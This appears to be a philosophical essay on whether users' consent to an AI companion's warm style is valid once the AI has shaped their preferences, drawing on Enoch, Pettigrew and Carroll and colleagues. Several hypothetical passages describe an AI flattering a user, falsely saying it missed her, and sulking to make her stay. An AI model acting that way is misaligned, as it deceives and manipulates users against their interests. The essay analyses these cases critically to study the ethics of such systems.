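Enoch holds that consent matters because autonomy does, and he distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say about something, and non-alienation is living by values that are one's own. People usually have both or neither, but they can have one without the other. If you stop a weak-willed friend from breaking his diet, you may bring his life closer to his own values while taking the decision away from him.

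Enoch's main example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She has the final say about what she eats, and she sincerely wants to give the food away. Yet her preference seems to belong less to her than to the society she grew up in. Enoch considers several explanations for this before giving his own.

The best-known explanation is Harry Frankfurt's, that a desire may fail to be a person's own if she doesn't want to have it, as with an addict who hates his craving. But the hungry woman may approve of her preference and be glad that she approves of it. Enoch thinks this makes her less autonomous, because the oppression has left no part of her that could object. His point also applies to Ana, since the month may have changed the standards by which she approves of her new wish.

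Enoch argues against locating the problem in what the woman wants, even though going hungry for no good reason is so bad for her that it may seem nobody could autonomously choose it. A woman in an equal society, he replies, might make the same sacrifice out of love, and the choice could be fully hers. Also, a good preference given to someone by unjust means would still not be fully her own.

Some philosophers look instead at the preference's history. They list the influences that undermine autonomy, such as coercion and manipulation, and try to define them without making moral judgements. Enoch doubts that this can work. A robber who says "pay or I'll shoot" is coercing you and a baker who says "pay or you get no bread" isn't, and the obvious difference is that you have a right not to be shot but no right to free bread. Even if such a list were possible, it wouldn't explain what the influences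 have in common. Asking whether the person would approve of her preference's history doesn't help either, because a deeply oppressed person might approve of how her preferences were formed.

Enoch concludes that a preference's history matters morally, because a preference is less than fully a person's own if unjust treatment of her shaped it in the relevant way. The hungry woman wants what she does because her society violated her rights. Nobody wronged the fox, since the grapes were simply too high. If the grapes had been rightfully his and Aesop had moved them out of reach, the fox's new preference would not have been fully his own.

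An injustice makes a preference less autonomous only if it causes the preference "in the right way." Enoch imagines being kidnapped and locked for years in a room with little but a piano, and coming to love playing it. He would never have played without the kidnapping, but his love of the piano still seems to be his own, because it came from playing and the injustice only put him in the room. Enoch admits that he can't say exactly which kinds of causation count. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious the injustice and the larger its part in producing a preference, the less that preference is one's own. He allows that other things, including false beliefs, can also make a preference less autonomous.

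One of Enoch's examples is close to Ana's case. Suppose the teenager came to prefer philosophy because someone lied to her about her prospects as a musician. She then lets you take her instruments. Enoch thinks her permission may not have the full force of consent, even if you weren't the one who lied.

Enoch doesn't apply any of this to AI. If we do, ordinary warmth gives no reason to doubt Ana's preference, because friendly replies violate none of her rights. Deception might give us a reason. But if the provider deceived her by calling the style "just a tone", the lie may have affected her day-30 preference in the same way the kidnapper affected the love of the piano. The lie led her into the conversations, which then formed the preference. She might have formed the same preference if the provider had told her the truth and she had gone ahead anyway.

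Deception within the conversations is more like the lie about the teenager's talent. If the AI tells Ana that it thought about her all afternoon, and she believes it, she may come to want the company of someone who thinks about her. The false belief is then part of her preference, which might not have formed without it. So a provider that is honest at sign-up but lets its AI say such things may damage her later consent more than one that misdescribes the style at sign-up but whose AI is honest in conversation.

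### Why a defective yes is not a licence to overrule

We normally have a reason not to interfere with people's choices, because we should respect their living by their own values. Enoch argues that this reason is weaker, and may disappear, when injustice has shaped the choice, a conclusion he calls dangerous.

However, losing a reason against interfering doesn't create a reason to interfere. Interventions often fail or do harm, and outsiders can rarely tell how much of someone's preference is due to injustice. Above all, the woman about to become a third wife keeps her sovereignty, her claim to decide about her own marriage, no matter how she came to want it. Enoch leaves the weight of that claim against other considerations to later work.

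The provider uses Ana's yes to defend its own conduct, and her yes also protects her from other people's meddling. An unjust history behind her preference weakens the provider's defence more than it weakens her protection. If the provider decides that her wish for warmth isn't really her own and quietly switches her to the plain style, it takes away her final say after already interfering with her values. If it leaves the warm style on because she asked for it, it respects her sovereignty, but it still can't cite her request as permission for whatever it did to produce that request.

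Leaving someone alone is also different from helping her. Enoch says that we often have reason to help a friend with a somewhat ill-conceived project, because it is his life, but that this reason is weaker if injustices against him produced the project. By the same reasoning, a provider might be right to leave Ana's settings as they are but wrong to make the AI more intimate because she now wants that. Mahari and Pataranutaporn's suggested policy, which would let a companion grow more charming if the user desires it, does not make this distinction.

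### Pettigrew's objections and his alternative

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers counterexamples to Enoch. One is a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. He can't end the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. Over the years he comes to value working with others so much that he would now choose to do so even if he could succeed alone. Oppression produced this adaptive preference, yet it seems fully his own.

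Enoch could reply that this man is like the captive with the piano, because the oppression brought him to the group and the work he did there changed his mind. That reply is plausible, but it relies heavily on a distinction that Enoch admits he can't fully explain.

In his 2026 essay on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew asks why some preferences that people form under unjust social pressure can support effective consent and others can't. He answers that it depends on the mechanism by which the pressure produced the preference.

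Suppose you offer a visitor an ornament from your shelf because you always want other people to have what they want. You developed this preference because your family punished you whenever you sought something for yourself. Sincerely wanting what your family demanded was safer than pretending to, since someone who pretends may slip up. Pettigrew thinks the visitor does wrong by taking the ornament, though less wrong than if you had never offered it.

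Pettigrew also gives a new version of the case of the patient who agrees to risky surgery. This patient grew up in a society where films, schools and parents taught that only a productive life has value. Nobody threatened him, but he had no access to other ways of thinking. He would rather risk death than live without working, and Pettigrew suspects that his consent isn't fully effective either.

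Holt, by contrast, has never wanted children. Society punishes childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt gives in and has a child. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Games that had looked dull and repetitive turn out to be part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, even though injustice led to the first child.

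Attention to the thing itself changed Holt. Pettigrew compares this with Iris Murdoch's example of a mother-in-law who finds her son's wife vulgar but, after careful reflection, comes to see her as "refreshingly simple". The threat of punishment leaves a person little room to decide what to want. A one-sided upbringing may leave that room, but it doesn't provide the alternatives a person needs to use it. Close contact with something, even forced contact, can leave a person free to make up their own mind about it.

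This account explains the piano case better than Enoch's does, because the captive came to love the piano by playing it, which is a way of attending to it. It also explains why the hungry woman's case is different, assuming she learned to want less because her society would have punished her for wanting more.

### Whether Ana's month was attention

Pettigrew discusses only unjust pressure, and nobody pressured Ana to pick the friendly style. But if attention can produce preferences that support consent even when the process began with injustice, it should also be able to do so when the process began with a choice from a menu.

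Ana's month looks a lot like attention. She spent time with the AI every day and noticed new things, for example that a bad meeting bothers her less once she puts it into words. That is a real discovery about talking, and it doesn't depend on what the AI is. If this is why she wants to continue, her preference resembles Holt's.

But attention improves a person's judgement only if what she attends to can show her that she is wrong. A bored child complains even if the parent hoped for a happy afternoon, and M. might have reflected on her daughter-in-law and found her as vulgar as before. An AI trained to please is less likely to disappoint Ana. If she hopes that it finds her interesting, it will probably say that it does, and the more closely its replies follow her hopes, the less she learns by attending to it.

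Simulated feelings make this worse if Ana mistakes them for real ones. She might spend a month paying close attention to affection that the AI doesn't feel. Whether any AI has feelings is disputed. Either way, if the provider adjusts the AI's displays of affection to keep people talking, those displays are poor evidence of what, if anything, it feels. A user who treats the affection as a performance avoids this mistake. She may still come to love the performance by paying attention to it, as a regular theatregoer might.

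Her attention was also one-sided, because she spent the whole month with the friendly style rather than the plain one. Her friends do give her some access to the alternatives that Pettigrew thinks people need. Marek has much less, so his consent is weaker, even if his AI is scrupulously honest with him.

The table applies the three tests to some ways Ana might have come to want more from the AI. None of the philosophers discusses these cases.

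| What changed her | Colburn: is it covert? | Enoch: did an injustice shape the preference? | Pettigrew: could she make up her own mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She found that talking about her day helps | No | No | Yes, by attending to the conversations |
| The AI praised nearly everything she said | Yes, if the praise would stop working once she knew | Perhaps, if the provider owed her honest replies | Less well, because she had poor information |
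| The AI said it missed her, and she believed it | Yes, if she would no longer want its company once she stopped believing it | Yes, if the provider is responsible for deceiving her | Less well, because she was attending to something that may not exist |
| The AI sulked when she left, and she came to prefer staying | Only if noticing the pressure would end the preference | Yes, if using her guilt in this way wrongs her | Less well, because wanting to stay spared her the sulking |

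The case in the last row resembles the ornament case, but the penalty is much milder because Ana can close the app, while a child can't leave her family. Pettigrew's reasoning allows for this difference, since a small penalty leaves a person freer to choose. The penalty is larger for someone who half believes that the AI is suffering.

The tests give the same result more often than the philosophers' disagreement would suggest. Under all of them, consent is not weakened if the user simply found that talking helps, and it is in doubt if false affection shaped the preference. The tests differ mainly in what a provider would have to find out. To apply Colburn's test, a provider could tell users about an influence and see whether they still want the same thing. To apply Enoch's, it has to judge its own conduct, and it has an interest in being lenient.

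### The objection that every preference has outside causes

Somebody might object that this singles out AI unfairly. Ana's love of her friends, her taste in music and her belief that honesty matters also came from outside her. If outside causes weakened consent, nobody would validly consent to anything.

Enoch and Pettigrew both accept this, so neither objects to a preference just because it has outside causes. The plain style would probably have influenced Ana too, since people came to like the colder AI more over the four-week trial. Ana had no way to spend the month that would have left her wants unchanged, so the provider didn't wrong her merely by influencing them. A critic has to point to a particular feature of the influence, such as a lie or a threat.

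This reply creates a difficulty for Enoch. Most people have suffered some injustice, and on a demanding theory of justice they have suffered a great deal, so many of their preferences would be less than fully their own. Enoch accepts this and says that any worry it raises is about politics rather than his theory. That is reasonable for small reductions in autonomy. But if an account implied that most people's consent was seriously flawed, Ana's provider could easily excuse itself by saying that her consent was no worse than the consent everybody else relies on.

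### The threatened circle

It is harder to determine whether cultivating Ana's attachment over the month wronged her at all. Suppose that, like an operation, it was something she could permit. Then it wronged her only if she did not validly consent to it. The provider cites her yes on day 30 as consent. On Enoch's account, that yes is defective if cultivating her attachment wronged her and that wrong shaped her preference. So to know whether her yes is valid, we need to know whether she was wronged, which in turn depends on whether her yes is valid.

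Her yes can't settle whether the month was wrong, because we have to answer that question before we know whether her yes is valid. If we assume the month was innocent, her yes is valid and confirms the assumption. We could just as consistently assume that the month was wrong, which would make her yes defective and unable to excuse it.

Enoch sees the danger and says that the injustice can't consist in the same damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain, but can consist in an earlier violation. Whether there was one in Ana's case depends on what she agreed to on day 1, before the AI had changed anything. She agreed only to a tone. If the provider needed her permission to cultivate her attachment, it wronged her during the month, and the yes she gave as a result can't have made that cultivation permissible.

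Dates help less when there is no clear beginning. A woman who drifted into a romance with an AI while writing job applications never chose its style on a particular day. A child who grows up talking to an AI may have no earlier preferences to consult.

In his 2024 paper, Pettigrew describes a version of the circle that doesn't depend on consent. We judge whether a society is unjust partly by whether its people get what they want. He imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others and the roles open to men reward self-interest. Women become somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more selfish, neither to an unreasonable degree, and everyone is satisfied. If their preferences are fully their own, we would hesitate to call the society oppressive. But on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are their own depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew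 worries that there may be no fact of the matter about either question, however much we learn about the society.

An AI that makes people want warmth and then supplies it does on a small scale what a society does when it shapes its members' desires and then satisfies them. We therefore can't tell from users' satisfaction alone whether the provider wronged them.

We can avoid this circularity by starting with a wrong that we can identify without asking whether users are satisfied or later consented. Examples include lying to Ana about what the style does, using her guilt to keep her talking, and selling what she said in confidence. Enoch similarly says that we can often rely on clear cases of injustice without a complete theory of justice. If one of these clear wrongs shaped Ana's preference, we have a reason to doubt her consent.

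This does not cover every case. Suppose a provider warns Ana on day 1 that the friendly style may change what she wants, never flatters her, lets her leave without a fuss and makes clear that the AI's affection is simulated. She taps "Friendly" thinking only about the tone, and after a month she wants more than that. Cultivating her wants for profit may still be wrong in itself, but that claim needs an argument that doesn't rely on her consent being defective. Without one, Ana's consent on day 30 is about as good a basis for continuing as most people's consent to anything, even if on day 1 she would have preferred to stay as she was.

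## Which of a user's changing preferences should count

Even a provider that has wronged nobody must decide how its AI should treat Ana from day 31 on. On day 1 she wanted quick answers with a little cheer, and by day 30 she wanted someone to tell about her day. The provider could follow either preference. It could also try to work out what she would have wanted without the AI's influence, or what she would want if she thought it over carefully.

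Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with a simpler case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but obeying would make her original request useless, since she made it to guard against this kind of change of mind.

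### Scoring the same sessions by different preferences

The 2024 paper compares several objectives that an AI system could pursue for someone whose preferences change. Most of them add up a person's scores for each session, as the real-time objective does, but they differ in which state of mind, θ, gives the scores:

U = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed over all the sessions

The initial objective uses the state of mind the user starts with, and the final objective uses the one she ends up with. The natural-shift objective uses the states of mind she would have passed through if the system had done nothing. The privileged objective uses a single state of mind that someone has chosen as the right one, such as the one she would reach on reflection.

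In the numerical example, Ana at first values a plain session at 1 and a warm one at 0. Five warm sessions permanently change these values to 0 and 3. The table applies the objectives, as well as the real-time objective, to 20 sessions and treats the plain style as doing nothing.

| Whose preferences do the scoring | 20 plain sessions | 20 warm sessions | Style with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
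| Ana at the start (initial) | 20 | 0 | Plain |
| Ana at the end (final) | 20 | 60 | Warm |
| Ana at each moment (real-time) | 20 | 45 | Warm |
| Ana without the AI's influence (natural-shift) | 20 | 0 | Plain |
| Ana on reflection (privileged) | Depends on what she would conclude | Depends on what she would conclude | Unclear |

The final objective most favors a system that changes people. It gives the warm style 60 points, 15 of them from the first five sessions, which Ana did not value at the time. Because it scores those sessions by her changed preferences too, the warm style wins after only five sessions, compared with eight under the real-time objective.

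The initial and natural-shift objectives give the same result here only because the example assumes that nothing but the AI would have changed Ana's preferences. In real life, she might have started a stressful job that month and wanted more company anyway.

If we count the preferences Ana would hold after reflection, the result depends on what we assume she would conclude. If she valued a plain session at 1 and a warm one at 2, warm sessions would score 40 and plain ones 20. If she valued a warm one at a half, plain sessions would score 20 and warm ones 10. Philosophers have described ideal judges who are fully informed, impartial and calm, but no user is in that state. A provider can't easily infer her ideal preferences from her behaviour either, since it would first need to know how her behaviour departs from them. Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that this departure is impossible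 to learn in general. Ana might also reach different conclusions if she reflected on day 1 than on day 30, and somebody would then have to choose between them. If the provider chose, it could present whichever conclusion suits it as her considered wish.

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that avoids picking one judge. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every state of mind the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

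EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here π is the policy, π_noop is doing nothing, and EU_θ is the total score someone in state of mind θ would expect from each. The warm style passes by Ana's changed values (60 against 0) but fails by her original ones (0 against 20). A mixture of styles also fails, because each warm session lowers the total by a point under her original values. Only the plain style is unambiguously desirable.

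This rule allows some influence, such as a tutor changing a pupil in ways the pupil would welcome both before and after. But it rules out anything the person would object to in any one state of mind, so in many settings it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all. The rule seems too strict for a friendly chatbot, since almost anything that changes people will displease some version of them.

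Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows why no formula of this kind can decide which preferences should count. Diana has an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she will be tired and won't want it. They give Diana's case the same scores as that of Bob, who would object to conspiracy theories until he came to believe them. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let the recommender convert Bob. A rule based only on the scores must give the same answer in both cases.

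Ana's scores could likewise come from a month in which she discovered that talking helps, or from one in which the AI flattered her until she couldn't do without it. To tell which happened, we need to know how the AI changed her, as well as what she wanted before and after.

### Users who arrive already attached

Ana's day-1 preferences seem the safest guide because this AI hadn't yet influenced them, though another AI may have. Suppose she moves to a new provider on day 31. It records what she wants at sign-up, and by those preferences 20 warm sessions score 60 and 20 plain ones score 0. The new provider hasn't changed her preferences, but by following them it preserves what the previous provider produced. As more people arrive from other AIs, fewer of them will have initial preferences that no AI has influenced.

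Carroll and colleagues call the resulting problem "reward lock-in". If Bob believes in conspiracy theories when he joins, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep showing them to him. If he later happens to stop believing, it will keep showing them until he believes again, even though he now objects. Similarly, a system that served the preferences Ana had on day 31 would stay warm even if a summer with her friends had made her tire of the warmth.

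Lock-in may do more harm when someone arrives with a problem. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who at that point endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Marek, the lonely night worker, could be in a similar position if he signed up convinced that people aren't worth the trouble.

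Whether an old preference should count may also depend on whether it was meant to last. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who most wanted to be a poet when he was young. This desire "was not conditional on its own persistence", meaning that he wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it later. When he no longer wanted it, he asked whether the old desire still gave him a reason to write poems.

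Ana probably wanted quick answers only for as long as she liked them. If her tastes change and she gets something else, that doesn't go against her earlier wish. Alice's request was different because it was meant to bind her later self. A user who writes "don't let me get attached to this thing" on day 1 is like Alice, and her wish still has some force on day 30, even if she no longer holds it.

Serving an initial preference can also make someone miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would hate living as one. Judged by his original ambition, the AI should make him a poet and keep him one forever, even though he would score every later day at −10. A user who wants a devoted companion above all else, and then finds the devotion oppressive,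 would have the same complaint about an AI that kept serving the original preference.

### No style is neutral

To ask what Ana would have wanted without the AI's influence, we need to say what "without" means. A plain assistant would influence her too, although the example treats the plain style as neutral. A month of brisk, competent answers might well make her less patient with friends who take a while to get to the point.

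Researchers who study recommender systems have the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues note that these researchers have compared a platform's algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed, random recommendations, other algorithms, and no platform at all. Each comparison measures a different effect. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a chronological feed, because every reply has some tone.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the provider makes the warm style its default and calls that doing nothing. Ana's "natural" preferences are then her original ones for the first five sessions and her changed ones for the next 15. Under these preferences, 20 warm sessions score 45 and 20 plain ones score 5, whereas under the previous baseline the plain style won by 20 to 0. The result for unambiguous desirability also reverses, and only the warm style passes, because each plain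 session now scores 3 points lower than a warm one by her changed values.

A rule that seems to protect users therefore partly protects whatever the provider already does. Providers change their defaults, as OpenAI did when it made ChatGPT's standard style warmer in November 2025. If each new default became the baseline for judging the next, many small changes could add up to a large shift in users' preferences without any one of them counting as much influence.

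Having no AI at all is a less convenient baseline for providers, and its results differ from person to person. Without an AI, Ana would ring a friend, but Marek might talk to nobody, and few people would say that his preferences after another lonely year were the ones to respect. Carroll and colleagues still find baselines useful for analysis and recommend more caution where a baseline is especially hard to define. A provider could follow this advice by comparing a style with several baselines and distrusting any conclusion that depends on just one of them.

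### Being glad afterwards

One clear advantage of Ana's day-30 preferences is that she has tried the friendly style by then. If she is glad she chose it, it seems arrogant to tell her that her less experienced self knew better.

Nudges steer people's choices by changing how the options appear without removing any. As Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a nudge as acceptable if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant information, plenty of time to think and no biases. The person judges by their own standards rather than the government's.

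L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself later saw a problem with judging a nudge by whether the person ends up glad of it. A government might nudge a man who would rather stay childless into adopting a child. If he grows to love the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge, it passes, even though he is glad only because the nudge changed what he values. In a 2021 Cardiff University blog post, *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew adds that even subliminal messages or a long campaign of emotional blackmail could pass if the person came to value the outcome enough. By the same test, an AI companion that made a user feel guilty until she moved most of her social life onto the app would be acceptable if she ended up happy there.

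In his book, Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad argument even when nobody has manipulated anyone. It ignores what the person wants now, and it values the rejected option by the preferences she ended up with instead of those she would have had if she had chosen it. On day 30, Ana compares a warm session, worth 3 to her, with a plain one, worth 0, and concludes that the warm style has gained her 3 points a session. But if she had stayed with the plain style, she would have valued it at 1, so the gain is 2, if we can compare the two Anas' scores at all.

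This difference can matter more than it does for Ana. Pettigrew imagines a café with two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Whichever menu you pick, you will prefer ice cream to sorbet. Yet you should obviously pick the first, because you will love what you eat.

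One remedy is to require the user's approval both before and after their preferences change. The friendly style would fail this test, because on day 1 Ana preferred plain sessions. Carroll and colleagues present unambiguous desirability as a more general version of the test. But approval at both times isn't enough. In a blog post, Pettigrew gives the example of someone who slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying childless. If he became a parent, he would value being a parent far less than he does now, and value being childless even less. He would approve of a nudge towards parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, but would end up with a life he hardly values.

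An AI could have a similar effect. If Ana valued a warm session at 10 and a plain one at 9 on day 1, and a month of warmth reduced these values to 2 and 1, she would choose the warm style both times, and it would count as unambiguously desirable. But she would be getting 2 points a session when she could have kept getting 9 from the plain style. Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly lower social satisfaction among users of an agreeable AI, which is a faint real-world parallel. A provider that asked users only which style they preferred would miss a decline like this, so it should also ask how satisfied they are.

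### Weighing past, present and future selves

If no single version of Ana should decide, perhaps all of them should have a say. Pettigrew suggests that a person facing such a choice should think of herself as a group made up of her selves at different times. Her present self decides on behalf of the group, as a chief executive does for a company. It uses its own beliefs about what will happen, but it takes a weighted average of what the different selves value:

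V(option) = α₁U₁(option) + α₂U₂(option) + … + α_nU_n(option)

Each U is how much one self would value the option's result, and each α is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

For Ana, we can simplify this to two selves, one from day 1 and one from day 30. If she keeps the plain style, her preferences never change, so both selves value the 20 sessions at 20. If she takes the warm style, her day-1 self values the sessions at 0 and her day-30 self values them at 60. Let w be the weight given to the day-30 self. The warm style is then worth 60w, which is more than 20 if w is above one third. With equal weights, the warm style is worth 30 and the plain style 20.

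Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts hardly any limits on how much weight people give their past, present and future selves, but he offers considerations for setting the weights. Most concern how closely a self is connected to the present one, for example through shared memories or values. He thinks past selves can count too, although the philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew answers with the example of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up many of her own interests to educate her. Roshni can reasonably give some weight to her grandmother's wish that she go to university. Pettigrew argues that people can likewise owe something to their own past selves, whose sacrifices they now benefit from.

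Ana's day-1 self gave up nothing for the sake of an AI's tone. But her earlier selves put a lot of effort into her friendships over many years, and she still enjoys the results. On Pettigrew's view, this gives her a reason to consider what those selves cared about before she lets the friendships lapse. Her having this reason doesn't entitle the provider to enforce it.

Pettigrew's account also discounts some preference changes that the real-time objective would reward. In his example, Fernando can commit 10% of his pension savings to charity now but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew gives a future self less weight the further its values are from the present ones, so the strength of Fernando's later preference can't settle the choice by itself. If a month of warmth made Ana value a warm session at 30 instead of 3, her later self would value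 the 20 sessions at 600. With a fixed weight of one third, the warm style would score 200 and the plain style 20. But if her values had moved so far that her later self's weight fell below one thirtieth, the plain style would score higher.

One difficulty with Pettigrew's advice is that the present self keeps changing. The changed Ana is a distant future self who deserves less weight on day 1, but by day 30 she is the one deciding and the old Ana is distant. Ana could therefore follow the advice correctly on both days and choose the plain style on day 1 and the warm style on day 30. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that reassessing the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

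They also see their own work as paying more attention to whether an influence makes the resulting preferences less legitimate. An Ana whom the AI had flattered for a month might share as many memories and values with the Ana of day 1 as an Ana who had discovered that talking helps. Connection alone would give both the same weight. In Pettigrew's later work on consent, how a preference formed affects what it can authorise, which suggests a reason to treat the two Anas differently. Pettigrew (2021) writes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy.

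The biggest obstacle for a provider is that somebody has to choose the weights and scores. Pettigrew wrote his book for people making their own decisions, and Ana may set her own weights as she likes. But a provider that wanted to justify the warm style would only have to claim that her later self deserves a weight of 40%. Asking Ana for her scores might not help, because each self has a reason to exaggerate. On day 1 she could rate warm sessions at −100 to make sure they lose, and on day 30 she could rate them at 1,000. Carroll and colleagues call this "strategic voting" and see no natural point at which it would stop.

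### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that we can tell welcome shifts in preference from unwelcome ones only by knowing people's meta-preferences, including their preferences about how their wants may change. They criticise the penalty in the 2022 recommender paper because some users are glad their preferences changed, and analysing what caused the change cannot show this.

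Two users could come to want more personal conversations in the same way, though one had hoped to become more open about her feelings and the other had hoped to spend less time on her phone. A provider would see the same induced preference shift in both users' data, but only the first user got what she wanted. Giang, an example in Pettigrew's book, values seriousness and can't see the point of joking, but he would like to value frivolity a little more and expects that he will if he spends time with his friend Gail. Someone might choose a warm AI for the same reason.

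Ashton and Franklin distinguish several kinds of meta-preference. A person with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. Another person dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them in future, so as not to miss out. People also care how their preferences change. They usually welcome changes that come from learning and experience, but object when somebody else changes their preferences without permission. Ana, for instance, might be happy to become more open, but not if it happened because the AI kept telling her how perceptive she was.

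An AI can change meta-preferences too, as Ashton and Franklin admit, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a serious illness might change both. They write that it is an open question how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

A chatbot may be able to influence a user's meta-preferences more easily than a recommender can, because it can discuss them with her. If it tells Ana every evening that opening up is brave and healthy, she may come to want these conversations and also to approve of wanting them. Her approval on day 30 would then have the same weakness as the preference it is supposed to check, like the approval of the hungry woman in Enoch's example. Asking what Ana thinks of her meta-preferences doesn't help, because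 the AI could have influenced that too.

It is better to use the user's day-1 meta-preferences, which are her preferences about how her other preferences may change. This carries less risk of lock-in than using her ordinary day-1 preferences, because meta-preferences let her rule out some changes and welcome others. Some risk remains, because she might later have good reasons to revise them. Charlie, for example, might begin by not wanting his chatbot to challenge him at all, then find good reason to change his mind. Many people will also have no opinion about how an AI may change them until somebody asks.

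Ashton and Franklin also go too far in saying that meta-preferences are the *only* way to tell the difference. If the AI makes Ana fond of it by lying to her, the provider has wronged her even if she never formed a view about being lied to. Meta-preferences are most useful when there is no such clear wrong, as when an honest provider cultivates her attachment and she ends up wanting more.

Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score a change in their preferences directly, as well as scoring each session. The effect depends on how a system uses those scores. Suppose that on day 1 Ana dislikes the idea of becoming attached so much that she scores the change at −30, and the system adds this to her session scores. Over 20 sessions, the warm style's real-time total falls from 45 to 15, below the plain style's 20. Over 30 sessions, it falls from 75 to 45, which is still above the plain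 style's 30. The system can therefore outweigh her objection with her later enjoyment if it keeps her for enough sessions.

Later benefits don't override a refusal of consent. If a patient refuses an operation, the surgeon can't go ahead on the grounds that the patient will enjoy enough healthy years afterwards to outweigh the refusal. So if Ana says on day 1 that she doesn't want the AI to make her more attached, the provider should treat this as a limit on what it may do rather than weigh it against her later satisfaction.

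### Different preferences for different decisions

The provider has several decisions to make, and different preferences can count for each, so it doesn't need to find one set to optimise. Ana's current preference on day 30 should normally settle whether she gets a warm reply. If the provider wants to deepen her attachment, it needs her agreement to that change, and agreement she gave before the AI influenced her is better evidence than agreement she gave afterwards. When the provider later assesses whether the month was good for her, it should consider both her earlier and later preferences, how satisfied she is, and how the change in her preferences came about.

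This division doesn't remove every conflict. The user who wrote "don't let me get attached to this thing" may ask on day 30 for a more affectionate companion. If the provider refuses, it overrules an adult's current choice because of a note she wrote a month ago. If it simply agrees, it ignores the one instruction she gave about this situation. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A friend she had asked for the same help would probably remind her of what she had said, ask what had changed, and let her decide.

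## Ways to improve the choice, and duties that do not depend on it

A provider could build that friend's response into its product by keeping Ana's note from day 1, showing it to her when she asks for something different, and leaving the decision to her. Other arrangements could also make a user's choice of relational style better evidence of what the user wants and permits. None of these arrangements fixes every defect in the user's consent, so some of the provider's duties have to apply whatever style the user chooses.

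Little research has examined how to ask users for consent. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues called for work on what users of AI assistants need to know in advance, how the consent process should differ between groups of users, and how to keep respecting users' autonomy as the relationship continues. They doubt that accepting terms at sign-up is enough, because users cannot foresee everything a general-purpose assistant will do in their lives. They also warn against asking users to consent to so much that it wears them out.

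### Better ways to ask

Ana chose a style by its label, so one improvement is to let people try several styles first. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing this with their three unlabelled AIs. A blind trial removes the influence of names and defaults, but a short one can't show Ana how a month with a style would affect her, and spending a month with each would change her before she chose.

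A provider could instead start everyone on the plain style and open the menu after two weeks. This would partly correct for newcomers underrating the plain style, but at the rate seen in the four-week trial, ten sessions would raise Ana's rating by only about 2 points out of 100. A plain start would do more for people who drift into a style, because the provider would ask them what they want. However, some people will keep the plain style only because it is the default, and Marek would get two weeks of brisk answers when he came for company. Nobody seems to have tested what people choose after a plain start.

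A notice can address users' ignorance by telling them how their preferences are likely to change. Its effect on choices of AI style also seems to be untested, though a provider could easily test it by showing the notice to a random half of new users. A notice on day 1 describes the average user and is easy to forget by day 30. Kirk and colleagues want systems that help people recognise patterns in their relationship with an AI that they wouldn't endorse if they knew about them. For example, Ana might get a monthly summary showing that she used to talk for eight minutes a day, mostly about work, and now talks for 25, mostly about her sister. This would be more useful to her than an average, but the provider would have to analyse her most private conversations to produce it.

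Asking the user again after a break removes some of the influence of habit and fresh attachment, but it doesn't undo a lasting change in what she values. Nobody seems to have tested this, so it is hard to say how long the break should be.

Limits that a user sets in advance protect her from a later self she doesn't trust. Gamblers already do this when they ask a casino to bar them. Ana might rule out romantic talk, or claims that the AI missed her. But her earlier self could be the mistaken one, so a permanent limit would be too strong. It would be better to let her lift the limit after a delay of a few days, on a settings page where the AI can't plead with her.

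The limit also has to last through the conversation. Users can talk a model out of a written instruction about its style, so a sentence in Ana's custom instructions would probably stop working just when she needed it. A limit that the provider builds into the model should hold better.

Finally, providers could let people change style without losing the AI's memory of them. Someone who would have to explain her whole life again has a reason to keep the current style whether or not she likes it. Keeping the memory removes that reason, but not the sadness of losing the old style's warmth. It may also preserve some of the old style, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a model given a profile of the user agreed more often when it shouldn't have. A provider could carry over facts, such as her sister's name, but not the records some AI companions keep about the relationship.

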